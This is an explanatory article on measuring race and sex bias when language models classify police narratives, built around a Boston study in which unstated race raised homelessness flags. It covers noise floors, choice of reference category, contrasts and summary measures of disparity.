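# Bias in language model classification when race or sex is not stated

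## What is being measured when a model classifies people whose race or sex is not stated?

A large language model is a program trained to predict text, and researchers use such models to sort large sets of documents, including police reports. When the documents describe people, a bias audit tests whether the sorting varies with race or sex. Most audits compare named groups, such as Black with White or female with male. Some also include texts that leave race or sex out, and in a few of these, the model gave a positive label more often when the information was missing than when the text named any group. A label is positive when the model classifies a text as showing the thing looked for, such as homelessness, even if that thing is bad. The clearest case is in *Using Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability* (Relins, Birks and Lloyd, 2025), a study of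 Boston police narratives. One model found homelessness slightly more often when race was unknown than when the narrative named any of four races.

An invented police note shows what such an audit compares. It exists in three versions:

- **Race named:** "Officers observed a Black male asleep on a bench at the bus station at 0300. Male had two large bags and gave no clear answer when asked where he lived."
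- **Race deleted:** "Officers observed a male asleep on a bench at the bus station at 0300. Male had two large bags and gave no clear answer when asked where he lived."
- **Race given as "unknown":** "Officers observed a male, race unknown, asleep on a bench at the bus station at 0300. Male had two large bags and gave no clear answer when asked where he lived."

A model that looks for homelessness should fairly clearly give the same label to all three versions of the bus-station note (race named, race deleted, and race given as "unknown"), because a man's race is no evidence of where he sleeps. This is not true of every task. As Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) point out in *Compared to What?*, a model may sometimes be right to rely partly on demographic facts, and testing whether the label changes cannot settle whether it should. With the bus-station note, though, if the label changes between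 the version that names a race and either of the other two, something other than the evidence about housing has changed it.

### How a language model labels a text

A language model used as a classifier receives instructions and a text, and it returns a label. The instructions often come from a codebook, a document in which social scientists define each category and its boundaries for human coders. *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough* (2026) describes these definitions as the measurement rules that any coder, human or model, should follow.

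In the Boston study, researchers asked models to look for mental ill health, substance misuse, alcohol dependence and homelessness in short narratives that officers had written after stopping or observing people. The model first wrote brief notes quoting the relevant words, then labelled the narrative positive, inconclusive or negative. The preprint, Relins, Birks and Lloyd (2024), gives the wording of one set of instructions for homelessness. A statement that someone has nowhere to spend the night counts as positive evidence, being found asleep in public is only inconclusive, and a vague reply to a question about an address does not count as evidence unless the person admits to being homeless. By those rules, the man on the bench should be labelled inconclusive, whatever his race. An auditor has to reduce the three labels to two to calculate a rate, and the Boston team grouped inconclusive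 with positive for the bias test.

A language model can label the same text differently on different runs because it draws each word of its answer from a set of probabilities. A text near the boundary between two labels may receive either one. Relins and colleagues therefore classified each narrative ten times and took the majority label. In a follow-up, *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability*, Relins and Birks (2026) used nearly 3,000 incident logs from a British police force and classified each piece of text five times. The five runs nearly always agreed when the model found no evidence, but agreed much less when it found some. Some texts were labelled "no evidence" on one run and "strong evidence" on another.

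Any audit needs to measure the noise floor, which is how often labels change when a model classifies the same text again. In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews (2026) pair responses that one model gave to the identical prompt with different random seeds. They define the noise floor as the share of pairs in which the two decisions differ.

The floor, meaning how often a model's decisions differ between runs of the same case, can be high. In *Instability Floors*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran sixteen invented medical cases ten times each through a model that made six yes-or-no decisions per case. On average, decisions differed in 8.7% of pairs of runs, ranging from 2.2% for moving a patient to intensive care to 17.9% for urging caution with controlled drugs, a decision for which the model had no stated criteria. Across six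 models, the overall floor ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%. Setting temperature, which controls randomness, to zero removed the differences in three of the four models the team ran on its own machines, but a model hosted by an outside provider still gave inconsistent decisions. *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026) excluded one model as too unstable to audit because its repeated predictions matched exactly only 3.72% of the time.

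### Disparity and error rates

The basic measure of an audit is the positive rate, the share of texts that receive a positive label. A disparity is a difference between groups in that rate, in percentage points, and "race not stated" can be one of the groups. Suppose an auditor has 100 notes, each in a version that names a race and a version that does not:

- Race named: 26 of 100 notes receive a positive label, a rate of 26%.
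- Race not stated: 30 of the same 100 receive one, a rate of 30%.
- Disparity: 30 − 26 = 4 percentage points.
- Errors, if 20 of the notes really concern a homeless person: the model catches 18 of the 20 in both versions, but wrongly flags 8 of the other 80 (10%) when race is named and 12 of 80 (15%) when it is not.

Only the last line requires correct labels, and it changes how to interpret the four-point difference. In this example, all four extra positive labels are mistakes. But the same difference could also arise if leaving race out made the model more accurate. If the model wrongly flagged 12 of the 80 people who are not homeless in both versions, but correctly flagged 14 of the 20 homeless people when race was named and 18 when it was not, the rates would again be 26% and 30%.

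Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, gives the standard formulas for two fairness measures. The demographic parity gap is the highest group's positive rate minus the lowest group's. The equalized odds gap is the larger of two differences between groups, one in the share of true cases that the model flags and one in the share of other cases that it wrongly flags.

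Correct labels are hard to establish for police text. Two people coded 500 of the Boston narratives by hand and disagreed on 10% of them for homelessness and 23.6% for substance misuse, so the research team had to settle those cases. Relins and colleagues add that a model and a human may agree only because they read an ambiguous note the same way. Official records do not provide correct labels either. Control-room staff in the British force had flagged 358 incidents for mental ill health, but the model detected no sign of it in the text of 121 of them, while 220 incidents with strong evidence in the text had not been flagged. After reading some of the logs, Relins and Birks concluded that the flags measured something different from the narrative and decided not to use them as a standard.

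Their human review also shows that a raw positive rate can be far from the true rate. The model found some evidence of homelessness in 9.7% of incidents. Correcting for the errors a reviewer found, such as mistaking a hotel stay for homelessness, lowered the estimate to 2.9%. When a classifier over-flags this much, false positives alone could account for a disparity of a few percentage points.

A group with a higher positive rate may be better or worse off, depending on how the label is used. A homelessness label might lead to a visit from an outreach worker or to more police attention. In emergency dispatch, a higher priority brings help to a caller sooner, but it also brings armed officers to a suspect sooner. When a label leads to help, the model's errors harm the people it misses, and when a label leads to suspicion, they harm the people it wrongly flags.

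### Two kinds of audit

An auditor can measure a disparity on real cases or on altered ones, and the two methods answer different questions.

An audit of real cases sorts them by the race or sex in the record and compares the groups. This shows how a system's decisions fall on the people it actually handles and, if the correct classifications are known, can also show which groups the system makes more errors on. It cannot show why the groups differ without further assumptions. If a model finds homelessness more often among men than among women, more of the men may have been homeless, or officers may have written about them in more detail. The method also depends on the group labels. Tomar notes that when some are missing, the audit can no longer show who benefited and who was harmed.

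A counterfactual test changes only the race or sex in a text and compares the model's labels, as with the note about the man on the bench. Since the evidence stays fixed, differences in people's circumstances cannot explain a change in the label. The test does not require knowing the correct label, because it is the same for every version. However, the test alone cannot show which version the model labeled correctly, and a gap found on a hundred chosen texts may differ from the gap in a year of police work.

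Which versions are compared matters as much as how they are edited. Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch*, gave eleven models transcripts of invented emergency calls and asked for a priority on a five-level scale. For sex, they compared a female version with a male one. For race, they compared a suspect described as a Black man with a suspect whose race the caller did not mention. In English, when the caller reported being followed home, describing the suspect as a Black man lowered the priority by 0.22 of a level on average. Because no version described a White man, the comparison cannot show whether the models responded to the man being Black or to the caller mentioning race at all.

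Even a careful edit to a person's race or sex also changes the wording of the text, and new wording alone can change a model's answer. Yang and colleagues swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions and found that a model changed its answer in 14.9% of them. When they paraphrased a sentence instead and left gender unchanged, the answer changed in 14.1%. The difference between the two rates was too small to tell from chance. Without the paraphrase test, the 14.9% would have looked like strong evidence that the model was sensitive to gender.

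A share of changed labels no higher than the noise floor does not prove that a model is fair, because a real effect may raise that share only slightly. Suppose a note receives a positive label on 30% of runs when race is named and on 40% when it is not. Two runs of the named version will disagree 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 42% of the time, and two runs of the unspecified version 2 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 48%, so the average floor is 45%. One run of each version will disagree 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 46% of the time, only one percentage point above the floor, although the effect is ten points. Bellibatlu and colleagues prove the general rule that, for a yes-or-no label, the expected share of changes equals the average floor of the two versions plus the square of the effect, here 0.1² = 0.01. The auditor also has to check whether the labels change mostly in one direction, which the disparity shows because it keeps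 its sign.

### Four meanings of "unknown"

The word "unknown" covers four situations that an audit can easily run together.

| What is "unknown" | Example | What the classifier receives |
|---|---|---|
| The text is silent | "Officers observed a male asleep…" | No statement of race, though other details may hint at it |
| The text contains the word | "…a male, race unknown, asleep…" | An explicit statement that race is not known |
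| The record field is blank or marked "unknown" | An empty box on the form | The narrative, which may still name a race |
| A model asked to infer race answers "unknown" | A name that fits several groups | The original text, unless someone adds the answer to it |

A text that doesn't state a person's race or sex usually still contains clues to them. In one of their two conditions, Young and Matthews removed every mention of race and sex and left only a name, such as Lakisha Washington or Greg Baker, because a name can suggest both. Pronouns also indicate sex, so a note that drops "female" but keeps "she" still reveals it. The Boston narratives had their names blacked out, which removes one of these cues.

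Writing "race unknown" adds information that leaving race out does not. People rarely write down what they do not know, so in a police note the phrase might suggest that the officer saw the person only from a distance or was passing on someone else's account. A model could respond to that suggestion without responding to race.

In real records, a race or sex field may be blank because the agency never asked or the person declined to answer. Tomar notes that in some settings these gaps are more common in some groups than in others. People with blank fields may therefore differ from everyone else in ways unrelated to the classifier. In a counterfactual test, an auditor creates the unspecified version from a text about a person whose race or sex was known, so the information isn't missing because of how the data were collected. When a model asked to infer race answers "unknown", the answer reflects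 the model's uncertainty, and the person's race may be obvious to everyone else.

### Three candidate explanations

If an audit finds more positive labels when race or sex is unspecified, three explanations are open.

- **An artefact:** the difference comes from how the auditors built or scored the test, and not from how the model responds to race or sex.
- **An effect of missing information:** the model responds to the gap itself, either by filling in (guessing the missing race or sex and judging the text as if the guess had been stated) or through a mention effect, in which naming any race or sex at all changes the label.
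- **Differential treatment:** the model labels otherwise identical cases differently because of the group to which the person belongs.

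## What did the study of Boston police narratives find?

The bias test was part of a larger study by Relins and colleagues at the universities of York and Leeds. They mainly wanted to know whether a language model could find signs of vulnerability in police notes as well as human coders do. Existing estimates of how often police deal with vulnerable people vary widely. One review of 15 North American studies found mental disorders in about 1% of calls based on dispatchers' codes, 6% based on surveys of officers and 9% based on fieldworkers' observations. Officers' written notes hold more detail than a dispatcher's code, but reading tens of thousands of them by hand is rarely practical.

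### The notes, the prompts and the models

The Boston Police Department publishes its officers' notes as "field interrogation and observation" records. The team used records from June 2015 to December 2023, excluding duplicates and anything under 200 characters. This left 32,218 narratives with a median length of 81 words, many of them full of police shorthand. In one of two examples printed in the article, a woman tells officers that she has a drinking problem and is homeless. In the other, a man who has been approaching pedestrians first asks for directions, then says he hopes to meet a girl for drinks, and adds that he is in Alcoholics Anonymous. Neither note mentions race, and only the pronouns show the person's sex.

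The researchers each coded 100 narratives by intuition, then compared their answers and agreed on definitions of the four vulnerabilities for the codebook. A narrative is positive for a vulnerability if it contains clear evidence of it, inconclusive if it contains only signs that might have another explanation, and negative otherwise.

The team then gave the definitions to the models in two ways. The codebook prompt quoted them word for word, as a human coder would see them. The custom prompt began as a simple request, which the team revised after reading the models' mistakes, largely because the models had labelled too many narratives positive or inconclusive with early versions. The two prompts can produce different answers on the same facts. For the man asleep at the bus station, two large bags might lead a model to answer positive with the codebook prompt, because the codebook lists having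 "a large number of personal belongings" in public as clear evidence of homelessness, while the custom prompt does not list belongings.

Three models labelled the narratives. Two were Meta's Llama 8B and Llama 70B, which have 8 billion and 70 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). The third was OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o. Both Llama models ran with both prompts, but GPT-4o ran only with the codebook prompt because it was expensive to use. This made five configurations of model and prompt. Each configuration ran ten times, and a narrative counted as inconclusive if no label had a majority across those runs.

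A first run on 4,000 randomly chosen narratives, detailed in the preprint by Relins and colleagues, shows how much the prompt mattered. The table gives the share of narratives that each Llama configuration flagged, meaning labelled positive or inconclusive.

| Vulnerability | 8B, codebook | 8B, custom | 70B, codebook | 70B, custom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental ill health | 52.5% | 6.8% | 18.3% | 4.2% |
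| Substance misuse | 57.1% | 12.1% | 25.3% | 12.7% |
| Alcohol dependence | 54.0% | 5.8% | 10.1% | 3.9% |
| Homelessness | 48.3% | 6.3% | 26.0% | 11.1% |

Changing the prompt shifted the share of narratives that Llama 8B classified as involving homelessness by 42 percentage points, far more than any effect of race or sex in the study.

### How far the labels matched human ones

Two people with no experience of this kind of work coded 500 narratives by hand, using only the codebook. The team had chosen the narratives to include plenty of likely positives, since a random sample would have contained few. The coders disagreed on 9.8% of the narratives for mental ill health and 11% for alcohol dependence. They disagreed about as often on homelessness, and more than twice as often on substance misuse.

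The models were best at ruling out a vulnerability. When all ten of GPT-4o's labels were negative, the human label was also negative in 98.9% to 100% of cases, depending on the vulnerability. Inconclusive labels were much less reliable. Even when all ten runs agreed on "inconclusive", GPT-4o's label rarely matched the human one more than 70% to 80% of the time, and for substance misuse it marked 48 narratives inconclusive that the humans had marked negative. Relins and colleagues conclude that an inconclusive label mostly reflects the model's own uncertainty. In the bias test, though, a change from negative to inconclusive counts the same as a change from negative to positive.

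Llama 70B with the custom prompt, which later gave the clearest race pattern, was not the most accurate configuration for homelessness. It disagreed with the human coders somewhat more than Llama 8B did with the same kind of prompt, and its labels varied more between runs. When each model classified 4,000 narratives ten times, Llama 70B labeled 5.7% of them negative for homelessness in most but not all runs, compared with 3.0% for Llama 8B. A slight change in wording is most likely to change the label of narratives with split labels like these.

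### Fifteen versions of each narrative

For the bias test, the team picked 100 narratives that each described one clearly identifiable person, with the four vulnerabilities about equally represented. They then used a script to have GPT-4o rewrite each narrative for every combination of five race values (unknown, Black, White, Hispanic and Asian) and three sex values (unknown, female and male). This produced 15 versions of each narrative, or 1,500 texts in all.

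Each race value therefore appears in 300 texts and each sex value in 500. Of the 300 texts with unknown race, 100 describe a woman, 100 describe a man, and 100 don't specify sex either.

The article describes the versions as identical apart from the demographic descriptors, but it reports no check of this, and a model asked to change one word may change others. The article and the preprint both include the classification prompts, but neither includes the instruction that told GPT-4o how to write an unknown version, or an example of one. GPT-4o may have deleted the word "Black" or replaced it with "race unknown". For sex, it may have replaced "he" with "they" or left the pronoun alone. The two sample notes above never mention race, so GPT-4o would have had to add a word to create a Black or White version, but might not have needed to change anything for the unknown version.

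The dataset card for the team's archived material, *VPFRC LLM Vulnerability Classifier Data* (Relins, Birks and Lloyd, 2024), lists one file with the 100 original narratives and another with the rewritten ones, and points to a code repository for the script that generated them. The published text does not settle what the models read as "unknown", so finding out has to start with these files.

### The regression

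The five configurations then classified the rewritten narratives for all four vulnerabilities. For each pairing of a configuration with a vulnerability, the team fitted a mixed-effects logistic regression, a statistical model for yes-or-no outcomes in which some observations belong together. Here the outcome is whether the language model flagged the text, and the 15 versions of one narrative belong together. The equation is:

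log(p_ij / (1 − p_ij)) = β₀ + β₁Race_ij + β₂Sex_ij + u_j

- **p_ij** is the probability that the language model flags version i of narrative j. The left side turns this probability into log-odds, which are zero at 50%, negative below it and positive above it.
- **β₀** is the starting point: the log-odds for a typical narrative when both race and sex are unknown.
- **β₁Race_ij** stands for four numbers, one each for Black, White, Hispanic and Asian. Each is the shift in log-odds when that race replaces "unknown". "Unknown" has no number of its own because it is the reference category, the group against which the regression compares all the others.
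- **β₂Sex_ij** works the same way, with one number for female and one for male, each compared with unknown sex.
- **u_j** is an adjustment for each of the 100 original narratives. If an officer wrote that someone was homeless, a model will probably flag all 15 versions, and if the note is about a traffic stop, it will probably flag none. This term absorbs such differences, so that the race and sex numbers reflect differences between versions of the same narrative.

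Log-odds are hard to interpret, so the team converted the results into average marginal effects, which are changes in percentage points. For "Black", they predicted the probability of a flag for every text as if the race were Black, predicted it again as if the race were unknown, and averaged the differences.

The average can hide a lot of variation between narratives. A shift of −0.3 in log-odds lowers a 50% chance of a flag to about 42.6%, a fall of 7.4 points, but it lowers a 5% chance to about 3.8%, a fall of only 1.2 points. An average effect of three points could therefore come from a small number of borderline narratives, while the clear cases hardly change. The averages also cover all 100 narratives, although only about a quarter were included to represent any one vulnerability.

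Because the equation has no interaction term for race and sex, its estimate of how much describing someone as Black shifts the log-odds is the same whether that person is a man, a woman or of unknown sex. An effect confined to Black men would be spread across all versions that describe the person as Black, which would partly hide it.

The article also does not state whether the regression used one majority label per text or all ten labels. With majority labels, each race value has 300 outcomes, so a three-point difference is about nine texts. With all ten labels, each race value has 3,000 outcomes, but the ten runs of a single text share any quirk in how GPT-4o worded it. The regression adjusts for the original narrative but not for the individual rewrite, so it would treat those runs as more independent than they are and overstate the certainty of the results.

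Each regression compares four races and two sexes with "unknown", which makes six comparisons. There are 20 regressions, one for each combination of five configurations and four vulnerabilities, so there are 120 comparisons in total. At the usual 5% threshold, about six of them would look significant by chance even if race and sex had no effect. A p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if there were no real effect. The team corrected for the number of comparisons with the Holm-Bonferroni method, which ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and sets a threshold for each. The smallest has to be below 0.05 / 120, or about 0.0004, the next below 0.05 / 119, and so on until one fails. That one and all those after it count as non-significant.

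The correction makes a false positive unlikely, but its thresholds are so strict that a real effect of a point or two can easily fail to reach significance. A non-significant result in this study is therefore weak evidence that race or sex made no difference.

### What the regression showed

Few effects survived the correction, and Relins and colleagues saw no consistent pattern across all the configurations and vulnerabilities. The article singles out these:

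| Configuration | Vulnerability | Group compared with "unknown" | Change in probability of a flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B, custom prompt | Homelessness | Each of the four named races | 2.07 to 3.44 points lower |
| Llama 8B, custom prompt | Homelessness and alcohol dependence | Named races | Similar pattern, more scattered |
| Llama 8B, custom prompt | Alcohol dependence | Asian | 5.4 points, the largest effect in the study |
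| GPT-4o, codebook prompt | Alcohol dependence | Black | 2.81 points lower |
| GPT-4o, codebook prompt | Alcohol dependence | Male | 1.99 points higher |

The study is relevant to the debate over unspecified race because of its homelessness result for Llama 70B. Every named race had a lower rate than "unknown", and the estimates for the named races were within 1.37 points of one another.

The article's text does not give the direction of the 5.4-point effect. The effect was probably a decrease, because the article describes Llama 8B's results for alcohol dependence as similar to the pattern for homelessness, in which naming a race lowered the rate.

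The article describes this pattern only for the custom prompt. If Llama 70B generally tended to flag people of unspecified race, we would expect the same pattern with the codebook prompt. However, that prompt produced many more flags and less consistent labels, which could have hidden a difference of two or three points. The current evidence supports the finding for one model with one set of instructions, and less clearly for a second model with the same kind of instructions.

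For GPT-4o, by contrast, the article reports a lower rate for Black people but no significant effect for the other three races, and naming the person as male raised the rate instead of lowering it. These results don't fit a simple rule that mentioning any demographic detail makes a flag less likely. They also don't prove that GPT-4o treated Black people differently from White people, because the article does not report a direct comparison of the two. The estimate for White people might have been nearly as large and just missed significance.

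### How the research team interpreted the results

Relins and colleagues find the results broadly reassuring. They think the significant effects in the two Llama models mostly reflect a tendency to flag more narratives when demographic information is missing, rather than differential treatment of racial groups. The exception is GPT-4o's two effects for alcohol dependence, which they consider worth investigating further because the model showed almost no demographic effects elsewhere.

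Their reading of the homelessness result fits the numbers, since the gap between "unknown" and the named races is larger than the gaps among the named races. But it only describes where the difference lies. The study was not set up to show why an unspecified race led to more flags, because it had only one kind of unknown version and no control in which GPT-4o reworded a narrative without changing race or sex. The article also does not report human labels for the 1,500 rewritten texts, so it is unclear whether the models flagged too many people of unknown race or missed some people whose race the text named.

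The team also plays down the effects because they are small next to the variation between repeated runs, calling even the 5.4-point effect "likely negligible" in that context. This is reasonable for a single narrative, where chance may well affect the label more than race does. It is less convincing for a large collection, because random variation largely cancels out over thousands of narratives, while an effect that always goes the same way does not. If the homelessness effect held across all 32,218 Boston narratives, a difference of 2.07 to 3.44 points would amount to roughly 670 to 1,100 flags. The true number would probably be smaller, because the team chose the 100 test narratives to represent the four vulnerabilities. When Llama 70B with the custom prompt classified randomly chosen narratives, it labeled 83% of them negative for homelessness on all ten runs. The researchers also warn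 that small effects could add up if someone used these systems at scale.

They also advise against using such models to decide individual cases, and the preprint does not endorse operational use of the aggregate trends alone.

### Newer models and later work

All three models date from 2024, and newer ones have since replaced them. The results may not hold for current models, especially since they differed among the three models and, for the Llama models, apparently between the two prompts. The study is now more useful as a well-documented example of the pattern than as a measure of how current models behave.

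Relins and Birks continued the work with a study of British incident logs, using a small model with 8 billion parameters that they had trained further on American data. The main result from Boston held up. When the model found no evidence of a vulnerability, human reviewers agreed more than 96% of the time for each of the four vulnerabilities. This finding concerns accuracy, however, and the team does not appear to have published a repeat of the race and sex test, with either the original models or newer ones. More may follow, since the University of Leeds lists April 2027 as the end date of the project, *A New Approach to Measuring Police Involvement with Vulnerable People*.

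## How can one category produce most of a measured disparity?

All four race effects in the Boston homelessness result are measured against the category of texts in which race is unknown. If that category is unusual, all four effects shift together. In an invented example with similar numbers, a model labels texts positive for homelessness at the rates in the second column. The other columns show three ways of reporting those rates, in percentage points.

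| Race in the text | Positive rate | Compared with "unknown" | Compared with White | Compared with the average of the other four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown | 40.0% | (reference) | +3.0 | +2.75 |
| Hispanic | 37.9% | −2.1 | +0.9 | +0.13 |
| Black | 37.5% | −2.5 | +0.5 | −0.38 |
| White | 37.0% | −3.0 | (reference) | −1.00 |
| Asian | 36.6% | −3.4 | −0.4 | −1.50 |

### One reference, four effects

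A regression cannot estimate a starting point and a separate effect for every category, because adding 1 to the starting point and subtracting 1 from every effect would fit the data equally well. Reference coding solves this by fixing one category's effect at zero. Each remaining coefficient is then the difference between its category and the reference.

The choice of reference category changes which effects a reader notices, although the five rates stay the same. When the reference is "unknown", the example seems to show four sizeable race effects. When the reference is White, it shows one large effect, for "unknown", and three small ones.

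The four effects in the third column also depend on a single measurement, because each is a named group's rate minus the same 40.0% rate for "unknown". If that rate had been 38.0%, the effects would have been −0.1, −0.5, −1.0 and −1.4. The four significant race effects may therefore be one finding counted four times. The Holm-Bonferroni correction does not prevent this, because it does not show how many separate findings the significant results represent.

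Whether "unknown" is a sensible reference category depends on the question. Johfre and Freese (2021), in *Reconsidering the Reference Category*, recommend using a control group when an experiment has one, but advise against using a residual category such as "other". In a counterfactual test, the unspecified version can serve as a control because it shows how the model labels the text when no race is named. The four coefficients then measure how naming each race changes the label, which is a reasonable thing to study, but they do not directly measure whether the model treats the named races alike.

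Using a named group as the reference carries the same risk. Young and Matthews's pain audit covered patients of four races and two sexes, and compared each of the other seven identities with a White man. Anything unusual about how a model handled White men would have affected all seven comparisons.

### How much of the spread comes from "unknown"?

The largest gap in the example is 3.4 points, between "unknown" and Asian. Without "unknown", the largest gap is 1.3 points, between Hispanic and Asian. But the largest gap uses only two of the five rates. A fuller method measures how far all five rates lie from their average, then splits that spread into two parts.

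Schad, Vasishth and colleagues (2018), in *How to capitalize on a priori contrasts in linear (mixed) models*, explain the method. A contrast is a planned comparison between groups or averages of groups. Here it compares "unknown" with the average of the four named races. With equal group sizes, the calculation is:

1. **Total spread.** The five rates average 37.8%. Their distances from that average are 2.2, 0.1, −0.3, −0.8 and −1.2 points. The squares of these distances add up to 7.02.
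2. **"Unknown" against the rest.** The named races average 37.25%, which is 2.75 points below "unknown". The contrast's share of the spread is 2.75² / (1 + 1/4) = 6.05. The 1 in the denominator comes from the single "unknown" rate and the 1/4 from averaging four named rates.
3. **Differences among named races.** Their distances from 37.25% are 0.65, 0.25, −0.25 and −0.65 points, and the squares add up to 0.97.

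The two parts add up to the total (6.05 + 0.97 = 7.02), so the difference between "unknown" and the other categories accounts for about 86% of the squared spread.

The share would still be 86% if every gap were ten times smaller, so it describes the pattern of the gaps but not their size. Chance alone would also produce some share, which serves as a benchmark. If all five true rates were equal and the measured rates differed only by chance, a category chosen in advance would still account for a quarter of the spread on average, and one chosen because it stood out would account for more. This is one reason Schad and colleagues recommend planning contrasts before seeing the results.

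In the published Boston figures, Relins and colleagues report four race effects for Llama 70B on homelessness, each measured against "unknown" and ranging from −2.07 to −3.44 points. Subtracting one effect from another shows that any two named races differ by at most 1.37 points.

The article's text gives only the two extreme effects, but the other two must lie between them. Wherever they fall, the difference between "unknown" and the named races accounts for 76% to 87% of the squared spread. This supports the team's view that the pattern is mainly a difference between unspecified and named race. But the 1.37-point difference between two named races is an estimate, and the true difference could be larger or smaller.

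### Why Black and White need their own comparison

Tests against a reference category do not show whether the other categories differ from one another. Connelly, Gayle and Lambert (2016) call this the reference category problem in *Statistical modelling of key variables in social survey data analysis*. If the effects for Black and White are both significant compared with "unknown", the model may still treat Black and White people differently, because the two effects could be different sizes. If only one effect is significant, as in GPT-4o's result for alcohol dependence, that does not show that the model treats the two groups differently.

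The difference between Black and White is easy to calculate, but its uncertainty is not. A standard error measures how much an estimate would typically vary if researchers repeated the study. For the difference between two coefficients, Connelly and colleagues give this formula:

SE(β_Black − β_White) = √[Var(β_Black) + Var(β_White) − 2 Cov(β_Black, β_White)]

The variances are the squares of the two published standard errors. The covariance measures how much the two estimates tend to err in the same direction. It matters here because both estimates contain the same "unknown" rate. If that rate is too high by chance, both estimates are too low, but the difference between them does not change.

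In the invented example, suppose each effect compared with "unknown" has a standard error of 0.8 points, and the five rates are equally precise and vary independently. The covariance between the Black and White effects is then half of 0.8², or 0.32. Leaving it out gives a standard error of √(0.64 + 0.64) = 1.13 points for the difference between Black and White. Including it gives √(0.64 + 0.64 − 0.64) = 0.80 points. An auditor who ignored the covariance would overstate the uncertainty of the comparison and might miss a real difference.

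A real example in Firth (1998), in *QV Calculator*, shows that including the covariance between two coefficients can change whether their difference is significant. The example models damage to five types of ship, with type 1 as the reference. The coefficients for types 3 and 5 are −0.69 and 0.33, with standard errors of 0.43 and 0.31, so neither type differs significantly from type 1. The difference between the two coefficients is 1.01. Without the covariance, this is 1.93 times its standard error, just below the usual threshold of 1.96. With the covariance, it is 2.30 times its standard error, which is significant. Two groups can therefore differ significantly from each other even when neither differs significantly from the reference.

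Published tables rarely include covariances, and only someone with the data can refit the model with another reference. A table can instead list a quasi-variance for each category, including the reference. A reader can then add the quasi-variances of any two categories to get the approximate variance of their difference. For ship types 3 and 5, the quasi-variances are 0.140 and 0.054, which give a standard error of 0.44, the same as the full calculation to two decimals. *Quasi-variances* (Firth, 2004) extends the method to a wide range of models.

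The Boston article reports effects and confidence intervals relative to "unknown", and these are not enough to test Black against White. Other researchers should be able to refit the regressions with a different reference category using the team's archived files.

### The summary measure changes the answer

Audits often reduce several group rates to one number. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, list the common choices, and four of them give these results in the invented example:

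| Summary measure | All five categories | Four named races only |
|---|---|---|
| Largest gap, in points | 3.4 | 1.3 |
| Highest rate divided by lowest | 1.09 | 1.04 |
| Average distance from the mean, in points | 0.92 | 0.45 |
| Variance between groups, in squared points | 1.76 | 0.32 |

Leaving out "unknown" cuts the average distance by about half, the largest gap by 62% and the variance by 82%. The variance falls the most because squaring the deviations from the mean gives extra weight to a category far from the others.

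The ratio between two groups' positive label rates depends on how common positive labels are. A gap of 3.4 percentage points gives a ratio of 1.09 when the rates are 40.0% and 36.6%, but 3.1 when they are 5.0% and 1.6%. For a rare label such as homelessness, a disparity can therefore look small when measured as a difference and threefold when measured as a ratio.

Some ratios also have a reference category built in. New York City requires auditors of automated hiring tools to divide each group's selection rate by that of the most selected group, according to the *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP). If an auditor included all five categories in the example, the rate for "unknown" would be the denominator for every named race, and the ratios for those races would run from 0.92 to 0.95. Without "unknown", they would run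 from 0.97 to 1.00.

Weighting by group size changes the result again. In a counterfactual test, each category usually has the same number of texts, so "unknown" makes up a fifth of the total. In real records, it might make up 2%. If the named races share the other 98% equally, the difference between "unknown" and the rest falls from 86% to 38% of the weighted squared spread, although none of the rates has changed. The largest gap stays at 3.4 points because it doesn't depend on group size. The weighted figure is more informative about the system's overall effect, and the unweighted one about how the model responds to each kind of text.

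Johfre and Freese suggest comparing each category with the weighted average of the others, as in the last column of the first table. This removes the single reference category, but "unknown" still raises the average. White is 1.00 point below the average of the other four categories, but only 0.25 below the average of the named races. Printing the rate for every category, which they also suggest, avoids this problem.

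Chance inflates every measure in the table. Lum and colleagues show that the measured variance is, on average, the true variance plus the average squared standard error of the group rates. If the rates in the example came from five separate samples of 300 people each, each rate would have a standard error of about 2.8 points. Chance would then add about 7.8 to the expected variance, far more than the 1.76 observed. Counterfactual tests are usually more precise because they compare versions of the same texts.

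Tomar gives an example of how focusing on the most extreme group can wrongly suggest that harm is concentrated there. After an adjustment meant to make a model fairer, accuracy in the hardest-hit group fell by a median of 7.6 points more than in the whole population. But comparing two runs of the unadjusted model with different random seeds gave a figure of 5.6 points. On a more suitable accuracy measure, the gap after the adjustment was no larger than the difference between seeds.

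### Dropping or merging the category

An auditor might remove an unusual "unknown" category. The 1.3-point gap that remains in the example correctly measures the difference between the named races, but the report no longer shows that the model labels texts differently when race is missing. Similarly, under New York's hiring rule, auditors must leave people in an unknown category out of the ratios but report how many there are, according to *The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection Issues Final Rules*, a summary by the law firm Paul Hastings. That count doesn't show whether the tool selected those people more or less often.

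The same summary says that auditors may also exclude categories that make up less than 2% of the data. This avoids unreliable rates, but Lum and colleagues warn that removing small groups can further marginalise people who are already marginalised. The exclusion can also remove the category that produces the disparity.

Merging categories can hide a disparity more thoroughly. Suppose the auditor combines "unknown" and Asian, which are equal in size, into "other". The combined rate is (40.0 + 36.6) / 2 = 38.3%. The largest gap, now between "other" and White, falls from 3.4 points to 1.3. The merge averages the highest and lowest rates, and it puts Asian people, who had the lowest rate, in the group with the highest.

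Merging categories can also create an apparent difference between named groups. If the auditor assumes that people of unknown race are White and combines the two categories in equal numbers, the rate for "White" rises from 37.0% to 38.5%. The rate for White people was 0.5 points below the rate for Black people and now appears to be 1.0 point above it, although the model's labels are unchanged.

### Testing the two questions separately

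A better analysis keeps all five categories and asks two questions: do the named races differ from one another, and does naming a race change the label on average? With "unknown" as the reference, the corresponding hypotheses are:

- **Named races are equal:** β_Black = β_White = β_Hispanic = β_Asian
- **Naming a race makes no difference on average:** (β_Black + β_White + β_Hispanic + β_Asian) / 4 = 0

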